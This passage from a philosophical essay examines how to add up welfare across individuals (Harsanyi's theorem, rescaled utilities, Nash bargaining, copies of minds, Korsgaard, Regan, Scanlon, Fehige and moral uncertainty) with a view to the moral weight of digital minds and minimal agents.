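1. Each individual ranks gambles consistently, as expected utility theory requires.
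2. The overall ranking, which says what is better for society, is consistent in the same way.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for every individual, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.
4. So the overall value of an outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and every weight is positive.

In symbols, W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ, where each a is a weight.

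A simple case shows where the addition comes from. Ann and Ben each have a utility of 1 if they win a prize and 0 if they don't. One coin toss gives both of them a prize on heads and neither of them a prize on tails. Another gives Ann a prize on heads and Ben a prize on tails. Both tosses give each person a half chance of winning, so by the third condition they are equally good overall. Expected utility theory makes the value of a toss the average of the values of its two results. It follows that

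W(both win) + W(neither wins) = W(only Ann wins) + W(only Ben wins).

If the value of nobody winning is 0, the value of Ann and Ben both winning is the value of Ann winning plus the value of Ben winning.

Someone who values equality for its own sake will probably object to this, because the first toss never leaves one person with a prize and the other without. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts that such a person has a principled reason to reject the third condition. Greaves focuses mainly on a different objection, Amartya Sen and John Weymark's, that these utilities may not measure well-being. For example, Ann's high figure for the pear might come from her dislike of risk and not from how good pears are for her. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one.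 The objection may trouble a preference utilitarian less, since a dislike of risk is itself a sort of preference.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights, even if its conditions are true. A weight of 1 for Ann and 1,000 for Ben satisfies all the conditions. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 lets us write the result as an unweighted sum, but he still counts for a thousand times as much as Ann. Greaves therefore agrees with critics that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

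The theorem also doesn't help decide whether moral worth requires agency, because it starts with a fixed list of individuals and doesn't specify who belongs on it. Harsanyi took the individual rankings to be preferences, which excludes a mind that prefers nothing. Greaves takes them to be rankings of what is better or worse for each individual, so a mind in agony can be on the list even if it can neither want anything nor act.

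### Rescaling everyone's utilities

One way to choose the weights is to give every agent's preferences the same range. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, do this by setting each individual's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 before adding:

rescaled utility = (utility − worst) ÷ (best − worst)

Suppose ten agents must choose between two options. Option A gives the first agent a utility of 1,000,000 and the other nine 0. Option B gives the first agent 0 and the other nine 10 each. Later, 1,000 more agents arrive with the same preferences as the first.

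| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum for the ten agents | 1,000,000 | 90 |
| Rescaled sum for the ten agents | 1 | 9 |
| Rescaled sum after 1,000 more agents join | 1,001 | 9 |

A plain sum picks A because of one agent's enormous figure. After rescaling, that agent contributes 1 to A, each of the other nine contributes 1 to B, and B wins. One practical reason to rescale, given in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019), is that nobody can then overshadow the others by reporting extremely high utilities. A single utility monster loses its advantage for the same reason. But rescaling limits only the intensity of each agent's preferences, not the number of agents who share them, so once the 1,000 additional agents join the first, A wins by 1,001 to 9.

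Rescaling can even make a crowd more powerful. Suppose the first agent leaves, and each of the 1,000 newcomers gets a utility of only 0.001 from A. If the original utilities can be compared between agents, the newcomers' preferences are very weak, and a plain sum favours B by 90 to 1. Rescaling raises each of these weak preferences to 1, and A wins by 1,000 to 9. For someone worried about minimal agents that are easy to create, this is worse than not rescaling.

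When there are only two options, rescaling amounts to a majority vote, because everyone who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one option and 0 to the other. The intensity of preferences matters only if there are more possibilities to compare. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a short list of modest requirements. One of these is that the choice among the available options must not depend on anyone's preferences about other options. Dhillon and Mertens relax this requirement so that intensity can make a difference.

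*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) defends a similar change with an example about five children. One plan gives four children 1,001 toys each and lets the fifth die of an illness. The other gives the four 1,000 toys each and cures the fifth. Four of the five prefer the first plan, but it is obviously worse. Seeing why requires considering other possibilities, such as the death of one of the four. Suppose each of the four has a utility of 1 for 1,001 toys, 0.999 for 1,000 toys and 0 for dying, and the fifth has 0.999 for being cured and 0 for dying. The plan with the cure then wins by 4.995 to 4. If each child's utilities are instead scaled from 0 for the worse of the two plans to 1 for the better, losing one toy counts as much as dying, and the plan without the cure wins by 4 to 1.

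Peitler and Schlag show that rescaling over the available options and rescaling over all the possibilities in a setting follow from different sets of conditions. The children's case favours using all the possibilities, but someone then has to decide what these are, and that decision can change the result. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) observes that relative utilitarianism is sensitive to adding or removing options that are worse than another option for some people and better for nobody. In the ten-agent example, suppose we add an option C that gives the first agent 0 and the nine others −990 each. Nobody would choose C, but the nine agents' utilities now range from −990 to 10. A is therefore worth 0.99 to each of them and B is worth 1, so A wins by 9.91 to 9.

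Rescaling also favours agents that care about only one thing. Suppose the red button makes a loud noise when pressed, and avoiding the noise is worth a hundredth of each person's range. A mind that wants only for someone to press the button has its whole range at stake, so it outweighs 99 people who want quiet. Shulman and Bostrom object that such methods may give a thermostat as much weight as a psychologically complex mind, and that they ignore the emotions people use to judge how strongly someone wants something. A defender could exclude thermostats or give them less weight, but she would then need the kind of threshold or status scale that is already hard to justify in the case of minimal agents.

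### Bargaining

Shulman and Bostrom have another objection to giving every agent an equal say. A powerful agent that would do well without an agreement may have no reason to accept one that gives it the same weight as everybody else. Bargaining theory takes this into account by starting from what each party would get if they failed to agree. In 1950, John Nash proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over that fallback:

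(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

where u is a party's utility under the agreement and d is its utility without one. Inflating a utility scale has no effect on this choice, because multiplying one agent's figures by a million multiplies the product for every possible agreement by a million.

In the original ten-agent example, suppose everyone gets 0 if they fail to agree. Both A and B have a product of 0, because each leaves somebody with no gain. But the agents could agree to a lottery that picks A with probability *p*. The product is then proportional to p(1 − p)⁹, which is greatest when *p* is 1/10. The first agent gets a 10% chance of A, however strongly it prefers A. After the 1,000 others join, the best *p* is 1,001/1,010, so the nine agents who prefer B have less than a 1% chance of getting it.

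The same thing happens when the parties divide a good. Suppose *k* copies of an agent each value the share *s* that goes to their group, and one person values the rest. If nobody gets anything without an agreement, the product is

sᵏ(1 − s)

and it is greatest when k/s = 1/(1 − s), which gives s = k/(k + 1). One agent bargaining with one person gets half. Nine copies get 90% and 99 copies get 99%. The group does just as well if each copy wants only a private portion, because the *k* + 1 parties then receive equal portions and *k* of these go to copies.

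This assumes that each copy is a separate party that can refuse the deal. If the copies always decide alike, one could treat them as one party and give the person half. A weighted version of Nash's rule has the same effect. *On the Non-Symmetric Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* (2015) sets out the version for many players, which raises each player's gain to the power of a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. With a weight of 1/2 for the person and 1/198 for each of the 99 copies, the copies together get half of the good. The formula works equally well with equal weights, so choosing these weights requires a separate argument.

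Bargaining also conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem. Peitler and Schlag point out that no social ranking that satisfies expected utility theory yields Nash's solution. For example, the lottery between A and B has a positive product of gains, although both of its possible results have a product of 0. In expected utility theory, a gamble cannot be better than its best result. Anyone who accepts Harsanyi's conditions therefore can't use the product of gains to measure how good an outcome is, though it may still be a sensible way to settle a dispute.

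The fallback is a more serious problem for a theory of moral worth. Suppose two agents are dividing 100 units, and if they don't agree, the stronger one can seize 80 and the other 20 are destroyed. Nash's rule gives the stronger agent 90 and the weaker one 10. If the stronger agent can seize all 100, the weaker one gets nothing. A mind that can neither help nor resist is in the same position as that weaker agent and, as in the argument from reciprocity, receives only what others choose to give it. Shulman and Bostrom say that this approach comes "perilously close to 'might makes right'". Copies would get 99% of a good only if they could withhold agreement, so bargaining doesn't protect copies that can't refuse.

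### Whether identical copies count separately

If making copies is the problem, one could count each copy for less. Dhillon and Mertens's theorem doesn't settle whether to do this because, as Peitler and Schlag note, it doesn't cover cases in which some individuals have identical or opposite preferences. Peitler and Schlag's own theorems cover these cases, provided that there are enough possible alternatives, and they give every individual equal weight, including those with identical preferences.

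A rule that counted agents with identical preferences only once would therefore have to violate one of the conditions. The result would be odd, because if one of two identical copies came to dislike turnips, their combined weight would double in a vote about a bridge, even though they still agreed about the bridge.

One could instead deny that identical copies are two minds. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences, not one. If they had only one, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would seem to be no moral objection to it. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, argues that one person can have two bodies. He imagines someone and a duplicate lying unconscious while their bodies exchange parts bit by bit. The two don't seem to change places at any stage, yet by the end they seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes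 that the same person occupies both places and will experience both awakenings. But that person might also experience two pains, so his view doesn't by itself show that the second pain adds nothing.

Wei Dai makes a better case for discounting in the LessWrong post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. He asks readers to imagine living in one of 100 identical simulations of the world, whose owners are running out of money. The owners can either shut down 99 of the simulations or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving simulations is 1 either way, so a utilitarian who counts every copy in full should be indifferent. Dai prefers shutting down 99 and suggests that most people would too. He takes this as evidence that further identical copies add little value as long as one survives.

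That preference may have another explanation. In one reply to the post, somebody else is running 50 more copies that are certain to continue. Being indifferent then seems more reasonable, which suggests that people prefer the certain option mainly because they don't want their world to disappear. They can care about that and still think that each copy's pain counts in full. If the owners offered a third option, saving one simulation but torturing everyone in the other 99 before shutting them down, few people would find the torture less troubling because the victims were identical.

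Another commenter compares minds to books, since a second copy of a book adds less than a different book would. This is a poor comparison. A second copy adds less because readers learn nothing new from it, but a moral patient's importance doesn't depend on what others can learn from it.

*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) tentatively takes the opposite view to Dai, suggesting that, other things being equal, running the same program twice produces twice as much conscious experience as running it once. Even then, counting may be difficult. *Quantity of experience* argues that unreliable or partly parallel hardware could produce a fractional number of identical experiences. And if agency matters without consciousness, the number of experiences doesn't settle the number of agents. We would need a separate reason to decide whether two programs that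 want the same thing have one preference or two.

### Giving each group of copies a fixed share

A rule could avoid these questions by giving each original agent a weight of 1 to share with its copies. If the 1,001 like-minded agents in the example were one original and its 1,000 copies, they would together contribute 1 to A, and B would again win by 9 to 1. But the rule needs a test for what counts as a copy, and each of the likely tests has a serious flaw.

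- **Having the same preferences.** The nine agents who prefer B have the same preferences about A and B. If the test looked only at those, they would count as one, and the result would be a tie. Ordinary people who happen to agree would lose their votes.
- **Being in exactly the same state.** Copies would count separately as soon as one of them saw or remembered something different, so a designer could evade the rule by showing each copy a different picture.
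- **Having the same origin.** Copies that had lived apart for fifty years would still share one weight. A designer could also evade the rule by training new minds from scratch to want the same thing.

Copies usually diverge gradually, so a rule could raise the combined weight of two copies from 1 to 2 as they become more different. One participant in the discussion of Dai's post suggests something like this, arguing that a tortured copy and an untortured one would soon become distinct individuals. Such a rule avoids a sudden jump in weight, but it makes the importance of someone's suffering depend on irrelevant differences. If two copies are in equal pain, it is hard to believe that their pain matters more because they remember different breakfasts.

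Discounting can also wrong the copies. If someone secretly made 999 copies of a woman, splitting a fixed share among all 1,000 would reduce her weight to a thousandth, although she had done nothing and her needs had not changed. An enemy could weaken anyone's claims in this way. The rule would also imply that killing 999 of the 1,000 was no loss, as long as the survivor was as well off as the others had been, because she would then have the whole weight.

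These objections apply to moral weight and are much weaker against sharing political power. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if people could duplicate themselves, a constitution might require anyone who did so to share their voting power with the copies. Otherwise, whoever could afford to make the most copies would win elections. Under such a rule, a copy might have only a thousandth of a vote, but it could still be wronged as seriously as anyone else. Bostrom and Shulman add that two beings with the same moral status can be subject to different rules, such as limits on the political power of copies that someone has mass-produced illegally.

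Sharing one vote among copies may even be fair to them. Bostrom and Shulman observe that people hold a person responsible for what she did years ago, and suggest that closely related copies might likewise share rights and responsibilities. A copy that remembers deciding to duplicate itself, and knew that its vote would be divided, has little reason to complain. That doesn't justify dividing the vote of a mind that a company copied without its consent. Sharing votes among copies also doesn't address new minds that aren't copies of anyone. Bostrom and Shulman therefore say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote.

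Sharing resources is harder than sharing votes, because 1,000 copies living on one agent's income might all run out of electricity. Shulman and Bostrom suggest requiring anyone who wants to create a mind to post a bond large enough to meet its needs, or issuing a limited number of permits. Either rule would restrict copying without making any existing copy's welfare count for less. But a total utilitarian could accept a limit only if it increased total welfare. If the copies' lives would be good and require few resources, the limit would need justifying.

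## Does respect for agents limit the adding up of welfare?

A limit on copying minds needs less defence if nobody has a duty to produce the greatest total welfare. Several philosophers think it was a mistake to add up welfare at all. They say that welfare matters because the individual does, and that an individual isn't a container for something valuable. If they are right, a billion passive minds might not outweigh 10,000 people, even if passive minds count.

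### Persons and cups

Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, traces the utilitarian sum to a comparison between a person and a society. A woman may sensibly let a dentist drill a tooth today to avoid a month of toothache later, because the same person suffers and benefits. Rawls thinks utilitarians extend this reasoning to a society, accepting losses for some members whenever others gain more, by imagining an impartial spectator who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and satisfies as many as he can. He objects that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because when one member of a society loses and a different member gains, the gain does nothing to make up for the loss.

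The complaint applies equally to beings without ends, although he makes it sound like a point about agents by describing these persons as having "separate systems of ends". If one passive mind is in pain so that another can have a slightly greater pleasure, the first gets nothing in return, and it makes no difference that neither can act. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, uses "welfarist" for views on which only experience matters but is not summed across individuals. Such a view keeps individuals separate and requires no agency.

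The complaint also doesn't refute every argument for the sum. Rawls says that comparing society to a single person is the most natural way to arrive at utilitarianism, but not the only one. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of individual utilities from conditions on preferences over gambles, without appealing to an impartial spectator.

Tom Regan, a philosopher best known for defending animal rights, argued that adding up welfare leaves out the value of individuals themselves. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, says utilitarians treat individuals like cups of sweet or bitter liquid, where only the liquid has value. He then imagines killing his Aunt Bea, who is old, rich and sour but wants to go on living. Nobody will find out, and part of her money will go to a children's hospital, where it will bring more joy than her death takes away. A utilitarian has to approve. Regan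 thinks the killing is wrong because Aunt Bea has inherent value, which doesn't depend on how happy or useful she is and is equal in everyone who has it.

Regan attributes inherent value to any "experiencing subject of a life". His clear cases are agents. In the new preface to *The Case for Animal Rights*, he says that raccoons, rabbits and people all believe, desire, plan and intend (Regan 2004). But he treats being such a subject as enough for inherent value and leaves open whether other things have it too. He also rejects Kant's restriction of such value to moral agents. So his objection to adding up welfare doesn't exclude a passive experiencer, though it doesn't clearly include one either.

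Korsgaard makes a complaint similar to Erich's in *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, where she says that utilitarians see people and animals only as places where valuable things happen. The utilitarian Richard Yetter Chappell has replied, in "Value Receptacles", that a utilitarian can care about each person's welfare for that person's sake. Someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers can regard the other's death as a loss that nothing makes up for, rather than treating the choice like one between two identical banknotes. She can still think that five such losses are worse than one. This seems a fair answer to the picture of the cup, but a utilitarian who accepts it still reaches the same totals, so a critic needs an argument against addition itself.

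### Good for whom?

Korsgaard's 2018 book *Fellow Creatures* supplies one. It holds that all value is "tethered", meaning that nothing is good unless it is good for some creature. A carrot is good for a rabbit because of what rabbits need. It has no further goodness that a cat would acquire by having the carrot. In a later manuscript, Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, applies this to addition:

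1. Whatever is good is good for someone.
2. What is good for one individual, added to what is good for another, is not necessarily good for anyone.
3. So the sum is not necessarily good.

Korsgaard illustrates this with Adam and Bella, who each have 6 units of pleasure. If someone takes some of Adam's chocolate and gives it to Bella, who likes chocolate more, he drops to 5 and she rises to 9. The total goes from 12 to 14. Korsgaard says that the change is better for Bella and worse for Adam, "and that is all there is to say", because there is no Adam-plus-Bella to enjoy the two extra units.

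Korsgaard's conclusion doesn't quite follow. Every debt is owed to somebody, and no creditor has a claim to the sum of a town's debts, but the sum is real and the mayor has good reason to worry about it. A utilitarian can similarly say that the total measures how much reason there is to act, since every part of it is good for somebody. Korsgaard also accepts that the parts are comparable, since she thinks that saving Adam's life does more for him than a piece of chocolate does for Bella. If so, the amounts can be added, and she has to show that their sum doesn't matter.

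Korsgaard relies on a moral argument from Kant, who said that something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, whereas something with dignity cannot. She thinks a rescuer who saves three strangers rather than one, just because they are three, treats each of the three as equivalent to the one and so gives them all a price. Chappell's utilitarian can deny this, because choosing the smaller loss doesn't require thinking that anyone is replaceable.

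In *Animal Selves and the Good*, Korsgaard accepts that her view allows a change in the name of the good only if it benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off. If she is right, moving resources from people to passive minds in the invented society with 1 million units would not be an improvement, because it would be good for the minds but bad for the people. But taxing a millionaire to feed a hundred hungry children would not be an improvement in this sense either. Korsgaard can't defend the tax by saying that it does more good, though she can still defend it as just by appealing to principles that are good for each citizen considered simply as a citizen.

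None of this requires the individuals to be agents. Adam and Bella could be rabbits. Sebo (2019) points out in *Review of Fellow Creatures* that Korsgaard's theory already includes animals as "passive ends". Agency does have a part in her theory of value, since she thinks that what is good for a creature appears as a reason to bring it about only from an agent's point of view. But this requires only whoever makes the judgement to be an agent, and the creature that benefits need not be able to judge or choose anything.

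### One life or many

Someone who refuses to add up welfare still has to decide whom to rescue. In 1977, John Taurek asked what a person should do if they could save either one stranger, David, or five others. He thought the numbers gave no reason to save the five. If someone told David that five deaths were worse than one, David could ask "Worse for whom?" Taurek would toss a coin, which gives each of the six an equal chance of survival. Korsgaard agrees that the numbers alone don't settle whom to save, because people owe rescue to each individual, and nobody has a claim to have as many people as possible saved. But a rescuer who can easily save everyone fails in a duty to anyone she leaves behind.

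Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to save one stranger or a million. T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why without adding anything up. His version of contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that each objection to a principle must come from a single person's point of view. If one person is on each side, their claims balance. If a second person joins one side and the rescuer still tosses a coin, that person can object to being treated as if they weren't there, so their claim breaks the tie.

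Michael Otsuka objected that the newcomer's claim succeeds only when combined with the claim of the person beside her, which looks like adding after all. A lottery weighted by numbers would also let her presence make a difference, while still giving the lone stranger a chance. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, also thinks Scanlon's solution fails, but argues that reasoning from individual standpoints leads to a compromise in which numbers count when lives compete with lives, but not when a life competes with headaches.

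Views of this sort are called limited aggregation. On one common version, a claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. In an invented example, the cut-off is a tenth, and someone must choose between one person, who stands to lose 50 units of welfare, and one of three rivals.

| Rule | A billion passive minds, 1 unit each | A million autonomous digital agents, 10 units each | One giant mind, a billion units |
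|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the claims | the minds win | the agents win | the giant mind wins |
| Satisfy the largest single claim | the person wins | the person wins | the giant mind wins |
| Ignore claims below a tenth of the largest, then add | the person wins | the agents win | the giant mind wins |

Limited aggregation protects the person from the passive minds because each of them loses so little. It would also protect the person from minimal agents with 1 unit each, but not from agents with more at stake. Agency makes no difference to these results. Claimants also do not need to be able to state their claims, since Scanlon suggests that a trustee could object on behalf of a creature that cannot reason.

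Derek Parfit thought that ignoring small claims was indefensible. The blog post *Parfit on Aggregation and Iteration* (2012) sets out his example, in which a community of just over a million people must choose between one more year of life for one person and one more minute for everyone else. If the same choice comes up once for each member, always choosing the minutes gives everybody about a million more minutes, which is nearly two years. Always choosing the year gives everybody only one more year, even though the year seems obviously more important when the choice comes up just once.

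Parfit's example is a strong objection to making each choice in isolation. A defender can answer that the community should compare whole policies, since each person then has a claim to nearly two years, which is larger than a claim to one year. This answer relies on the small benefits building up within the same lives. A billion passive minds that each get 1 unit never have more than 1 unit each, so the example gives little support for adding up their welfare.

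Regan's rights view yields similar verdicts. If a lifeboat cannot hold everyone, he would throw a million dogs overboard before one human, because death harms the human more than it harms any single dog. Some critics reply that the dogs' experiences together are worth more. Daniel Kary points out, in *Regan's Lifeboat Case and the Additive Assumption* (2020), that this assumes the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. Kary would save the human because a human's possible experiences are more valuable. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) disputes this solution. It is certainly awkward for Regan, since it judges individuals by the experiences they contain. And when the harms are equal, Regan himself would save the larger number, so he would have to save a million digital agents over one person if each agent had as much to lose as she did.

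### Duties that give no reason to make more agents

Agency may still matter by limiting what people may do to an agent. Korsgaard expects others not to interfere with her projects without an important reason, and she thinks consistency requires her to treat their projects the same way. Mogensen's argument about autonomous beings without feelings also leads to duties of this kind. Robert Nozick called such duties side constraints. A side constraint forbids a person to violate anyone's rights, but doesn't require her to minimize the total number of violations or maximize the number of beings whose rights she respects.

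Anyone who makes a promise should keep it, but that is no reason to make as many promises as possible. Similarly, if an agent that takes few resources to make has a right against interference, people must leave it alone once it exists, but they wrong nobody by not making it. So the right does not imply that a society ought to turn its resources into minimal agents. Such constraints also protect people, since nobody may kill a person to free resources for a hundred million programs.

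Singer thought Regan applied constraints inconsistently, because someone willing to throw a dog from a lifeboat should also be willing to experiment on a sick dog to save humans with the same disease. Regan answered that no violation of rights put anyone in the lifeboat, whereas a laboratory has already treated the animal as a resource. This answer depends on how the dog came to be in its situation. If a family pet and its owners all caught the disease at home, no earlier violation would distinguish the two cases. Regan would then have to say that experimenting on the dog uses it in a way that throwing it overboard does not.

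A huge number of constraints might still leave people free to do very little. A person can obey a billion duties not to kill by sitting still, but no one can sit still all the time. Suppose an ordinary day's activities carry a one-in-a-million chance of destroying any given minimal agent. With 100 million such agents, a person could expect to destroy 100 of them a day. She can do almost nothing if the constraint forbids every such risk. She can live normally if it forbids only deliberate harm, or only large risks, just as the rules of the road let people drive even though they might hit a pedestrian.

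Electricity is a harder problem. The 100 million agents in the earlier example use all of the society's 1 million units. If someone made them overnight, switching them off could count either as killing them or as ceasing to help them. If it counts as killing, the 10,000 people may have to go without food. If it counts as ceasing to help, the people may keep their resources, but then a right against interference gives the agents very little protection. Shulman and Bostrom propose that anyone who creates a mind should post a bond. This would avoid the choice, but only if every creator posted one.

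Duties not to interfere also usually come with duties to help. Godfrey-Smith's *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures* (2021) quotes Korsgaard as saying that people expect others "even to help us pursue them should the need arise". Giving one minute of help to each of 100 million agents would take 190 years without a break. Korsgaard limits the duty to rescue by the burden on the rescuer, which she says may grow as more people need saving. A person therefore doesn't have to spend her whole life helping, however many agents need it. But this limit doesn't settle whether she should spend her next free minute on a human neighbour or on one of the programs.

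Agency matters here to some extent, because only a being that makes choices can have a right to have them respected. But a right not to suffer pain can also be a side constraint. If people may not torture a passive mind and have no duty to create contented ones, a view that bases moral worth on sentience can limit the adding up of welfare in the same way.

Relying on agency alone would make the crowding worse. Godfrey-Smith notes that Korsgaard and Martha Nussbaum base their views on agency, yet both limit their concern to sentient beings. For Nussbaum, injustice is the wrongful thwarting of a creature's striving. He doubts that the kind of good a being seeks depends on sentience. When researchers played the sound of a flying bee to evening primroses, the flowers produced sweeter nectar within three minutes, apparently to attract pollinators. Godfrey-Smith thinks plants like these pass the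 kind of test for agency that Korsgaard's theory uses, although he doubts that they feel anything. If passing it were enough for a right against interference, gardeners would have to justify pulling each weed.

### Making and replacing beings

Constraints apply once a being exists, but the worry about easily created minds was mostly about which beings to create. Korsgaard's view has an unusual implication for that question. She compares a world in which everyone has enough with a crowded one in which people fight over food and water. If the two populations have no members in common, neither world is better for anyone. She concludes that we can compare the worlds only as things an agent might create. A creator of sentient beings owes whoever gets created as good a world as possible. Destroying the crowded world to make room for the other would be bad for many individuals and better for no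 one.

The creator's duty applies only to someone who is already going to create, so it gives no reason to fill a world with contented minds. It might still give a creator reason to choose unusual minds. If the choice is between making people with a welfare of 50 and making one giant mind with a welfare of a billion, "whoever gets created" would be far better off as the giant mind. Korsgaard could say that the duty is to give each creature a life that is good for its kind, which ranks neither option above the other. On both readings, the duty is owed to sentient beings, whether or not they can act.

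Singer asked when it is acceptable to kill one being and create another. An old defence of meat-eating says that a farmer who painlessly kills a happy pig and raises another just as happy does no harm overall, since the second pig would not otherwise have lived. In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer was prepared to accept this for beings that feel but have no conception of themselves as existing over time. He denied that it applies to people:

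1. A self-aware being has preferences about its own future, such as to finish a book or see its children grow up.
2. Killing it frustrates those preferences.
3. A new being's satisfied preferences do not make up for the frustrated ones.
4. So self-aware beings are not replaceable.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart attacked the third step. If preference utilitarians add up satisfied preferences, a person seems to be a cup for preferences just as a pig is a cup for pleasures. The invented society can run 10,000 minimal agents on the 100 units of resources that support one person. If each agent fully satisfies preferences worth 1 unit, killing a person whose plans are worth 50 units to run these agents instead seems to produce a net gain of 9,950.

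Singer answered in the second edition (1993) with a moral ledger. Creating a preference incurs a debt, and satisfying it only cancels the debt. The 10,000 agents then add nothing, and killing the person is a loss of 50. But the ledger makes it look wrong to have a child, because even a happy child will want some things she never gets. Singer saw this difficulty and tried comparing life to a journey. Never starting the journey wrongs nobody, but stopping a traveller who has already put effort and hope into arriving is a serious loss.

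His argument depends on foresight and desire. Intentional action is not enough, since a rat can act to get food without having any plans for next month. It is also not necessary, because a Weather Watcher that hopes for a sunny spring has a preference about its future but can do nothing about it. A view based on sentience can resist replacement without requiring foresight or desire, if it counts only the welfare of beings that will exist whatever people decide. On that view, killing a happy mouse deprives it of future pleasure, and breeding another does not make up for the loss.

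Narveson's claim that there is no duty to create happy people rests on a similar thought about who benefits. A duty to make people happy is a duty to benefit someone, and if a couple stays childless, nobody has missed a benefit. But if they have a miserable child, somebody suffers. This is one possible reason for treating the creation of happy and miserable lives differently. It applies to any being that can have a good or bad life, including easily made agents and passive minds, so it doesn't require agency either.

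Narveson's slogan suggests that adding a happy being makes the world neither better nor worse. The philosopher John Broome has shown how hard it is to make this idea precise. If adding a mind with a welfare of 1 is exactly as good as not adding it, and so is adding the same mind with a welfare of 5, then the two additions must be equally good, even though the second is better for the mind and worse for nobody.

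Someone could say instead that adding the mind makes the world neither better nor worse, nor exactly as good. Broome finds another problem with this. Compare three outcomes:

- **A:** a person has a welfare of 50, and nobody makes the mind.
- **B:** the person has 50, and the mind has 1.
- **C:** the person has 49, and the mind has 5.

B is not worse than A, because adding the mind is neutral. C is better than B, if gains and losses add up among beings who exist in both outcomes. C therefore cannot be worse than A, because B would then be worse than A too. Yet the person has lost something in C, and the only compensation is a mind that nobody had any reason to make. Neutrality therefore removes the duty to build minds that take few resources to make, but it gives no reason, in terms of better and worse outcomes, to object when building them makes other people worse off. Korsgaard would reject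 the step from B to C, because it sets one being's gain against another's loss.

Christoph Fehige (1998), in "A Pareto Principle for Possible People", applied similar reasoning to desires. Suppose someone paints the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and gives Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her new desire is satisfied, but Fehige thinks she is no better off than if she had never had it. In his view, what matters is avoiding unsatisfied desires, so a new satisfied desire is worth no more than no desire at all.

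Fehige's view gives a precise answer to the problem of minds that want only fourteen stars in the sky. A billion of them have no unsatisfied desires, so they score 0, the same as if nobody had made them. The same goes for any minimal agent that always gets what it wants. But a woman who satisfies a thousand desires and dies with one unfulfilled scores below 0, so by this measure it would have been better if she had never existed. No populated world can be better than an empty one, and almost any real population is worse. Fehige was willing to accept much of this. The theory may not reassure people who wanted to stop contented minds from replacing humanity, because it implies that it would be better still if humanity had no successors at all.

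Killing the people alive now is different, because it would frustrate their desire to go on living. But if we add up frustrated desires, those of all future generations might outweigh those of the people killed, so Fehige's principle needs a limit on addition or a constraint against killing.

The view that satisfying a new desire adds nothing, while frustrating one makes the world worse, doesn't require agency, because a being that can want things but cannot act on them still has desires that can be frustrated. Someone who cares only about feelings can hold a similar view, on which a new pleasure nobody was missing adds nothing while every pain makes the world worse. This view also removes the reason to create contented passive minds, and it has the same drawback, since it implies that a long and happy life with one headache would be worse than no life.

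## What should someone do who is unsure whether agency is required?

The arguments for an agency requirement and the objections to it both have gaps, so a careful person may lean towards the requirement without being sure of it. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident that passive experiencers don't count morally, and she has to advise the invented society on how to spend its million units of resources. On one leading method for acting on moral doubt, she would still recommend spending them on passive minds rather than on people, because her 10 per cent doubt is enough for those minds to dominate the calculation again.

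### Expected moral value

Someone who is unsure can treat doubt about morality like doubt about anything else. She multiplies each option's value on each moral theory by her confidence in that theory, adds the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this method as the default whenever the theories measure value on a common scale.

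In the example, a unit of resources spent on passive minds yields 1,000 units of welfare if they count and nothing if they don't. Its expected value is

(0.9 × 0) + (0.1 × 1,000) = 100

People yield 0.5 whether or not agency is required. The passive minds' yield falls from 2,000 times that figure to 200 times. To remove their lead, she would need to be more than 99.95 per cent confident in the agency requirement, and few disputed claims in philosophy deserve that much confidence.

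MacAskill and colleagues argue that someone can assign probabilities to moral theories even though a theory is either true or false and not a matter of chance. They compare this to betting on the thousandth digit of pi. The digit is not a matter of chance either, but someone who hasn't worked it out can sensibly pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. They also describe Sophie, who is sure she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken is a person. She may not know whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be odd if she had to find out before deciding what to eat.

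The obvious alternative, acting on the theory she thinks most likely, can give different answers depending on how she divides the theories up. Suppose she is 60 per cent confident that moral status requires agency and 40 per cent confident that feeling is enough. The most likely theory then excludes passive minds. But if she splits the 60 per cent evenly between a theory that requires intentional action and one that requires autonomy, each gets 30 per cent. The most likely theory is now that feeling is enough, which includes passive minds, even though her confidence that they have moral status has not changed.

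She could avoid this by choosing the option most likely to be right, but that ignores how much is at stake. In one of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, a doctor, Susan, can give a scarce medicine to a human patient, to a chimpanzee, or share it between them. She thinks the chimpanzee's welfare is equally likely to matter a great deal or not at all. Sharing is slightly wrong on both views, whereas each of the other options is extremely wrong on one of them. Sharing seems the sensible choice even though Susan is certain that it isn't the best one.

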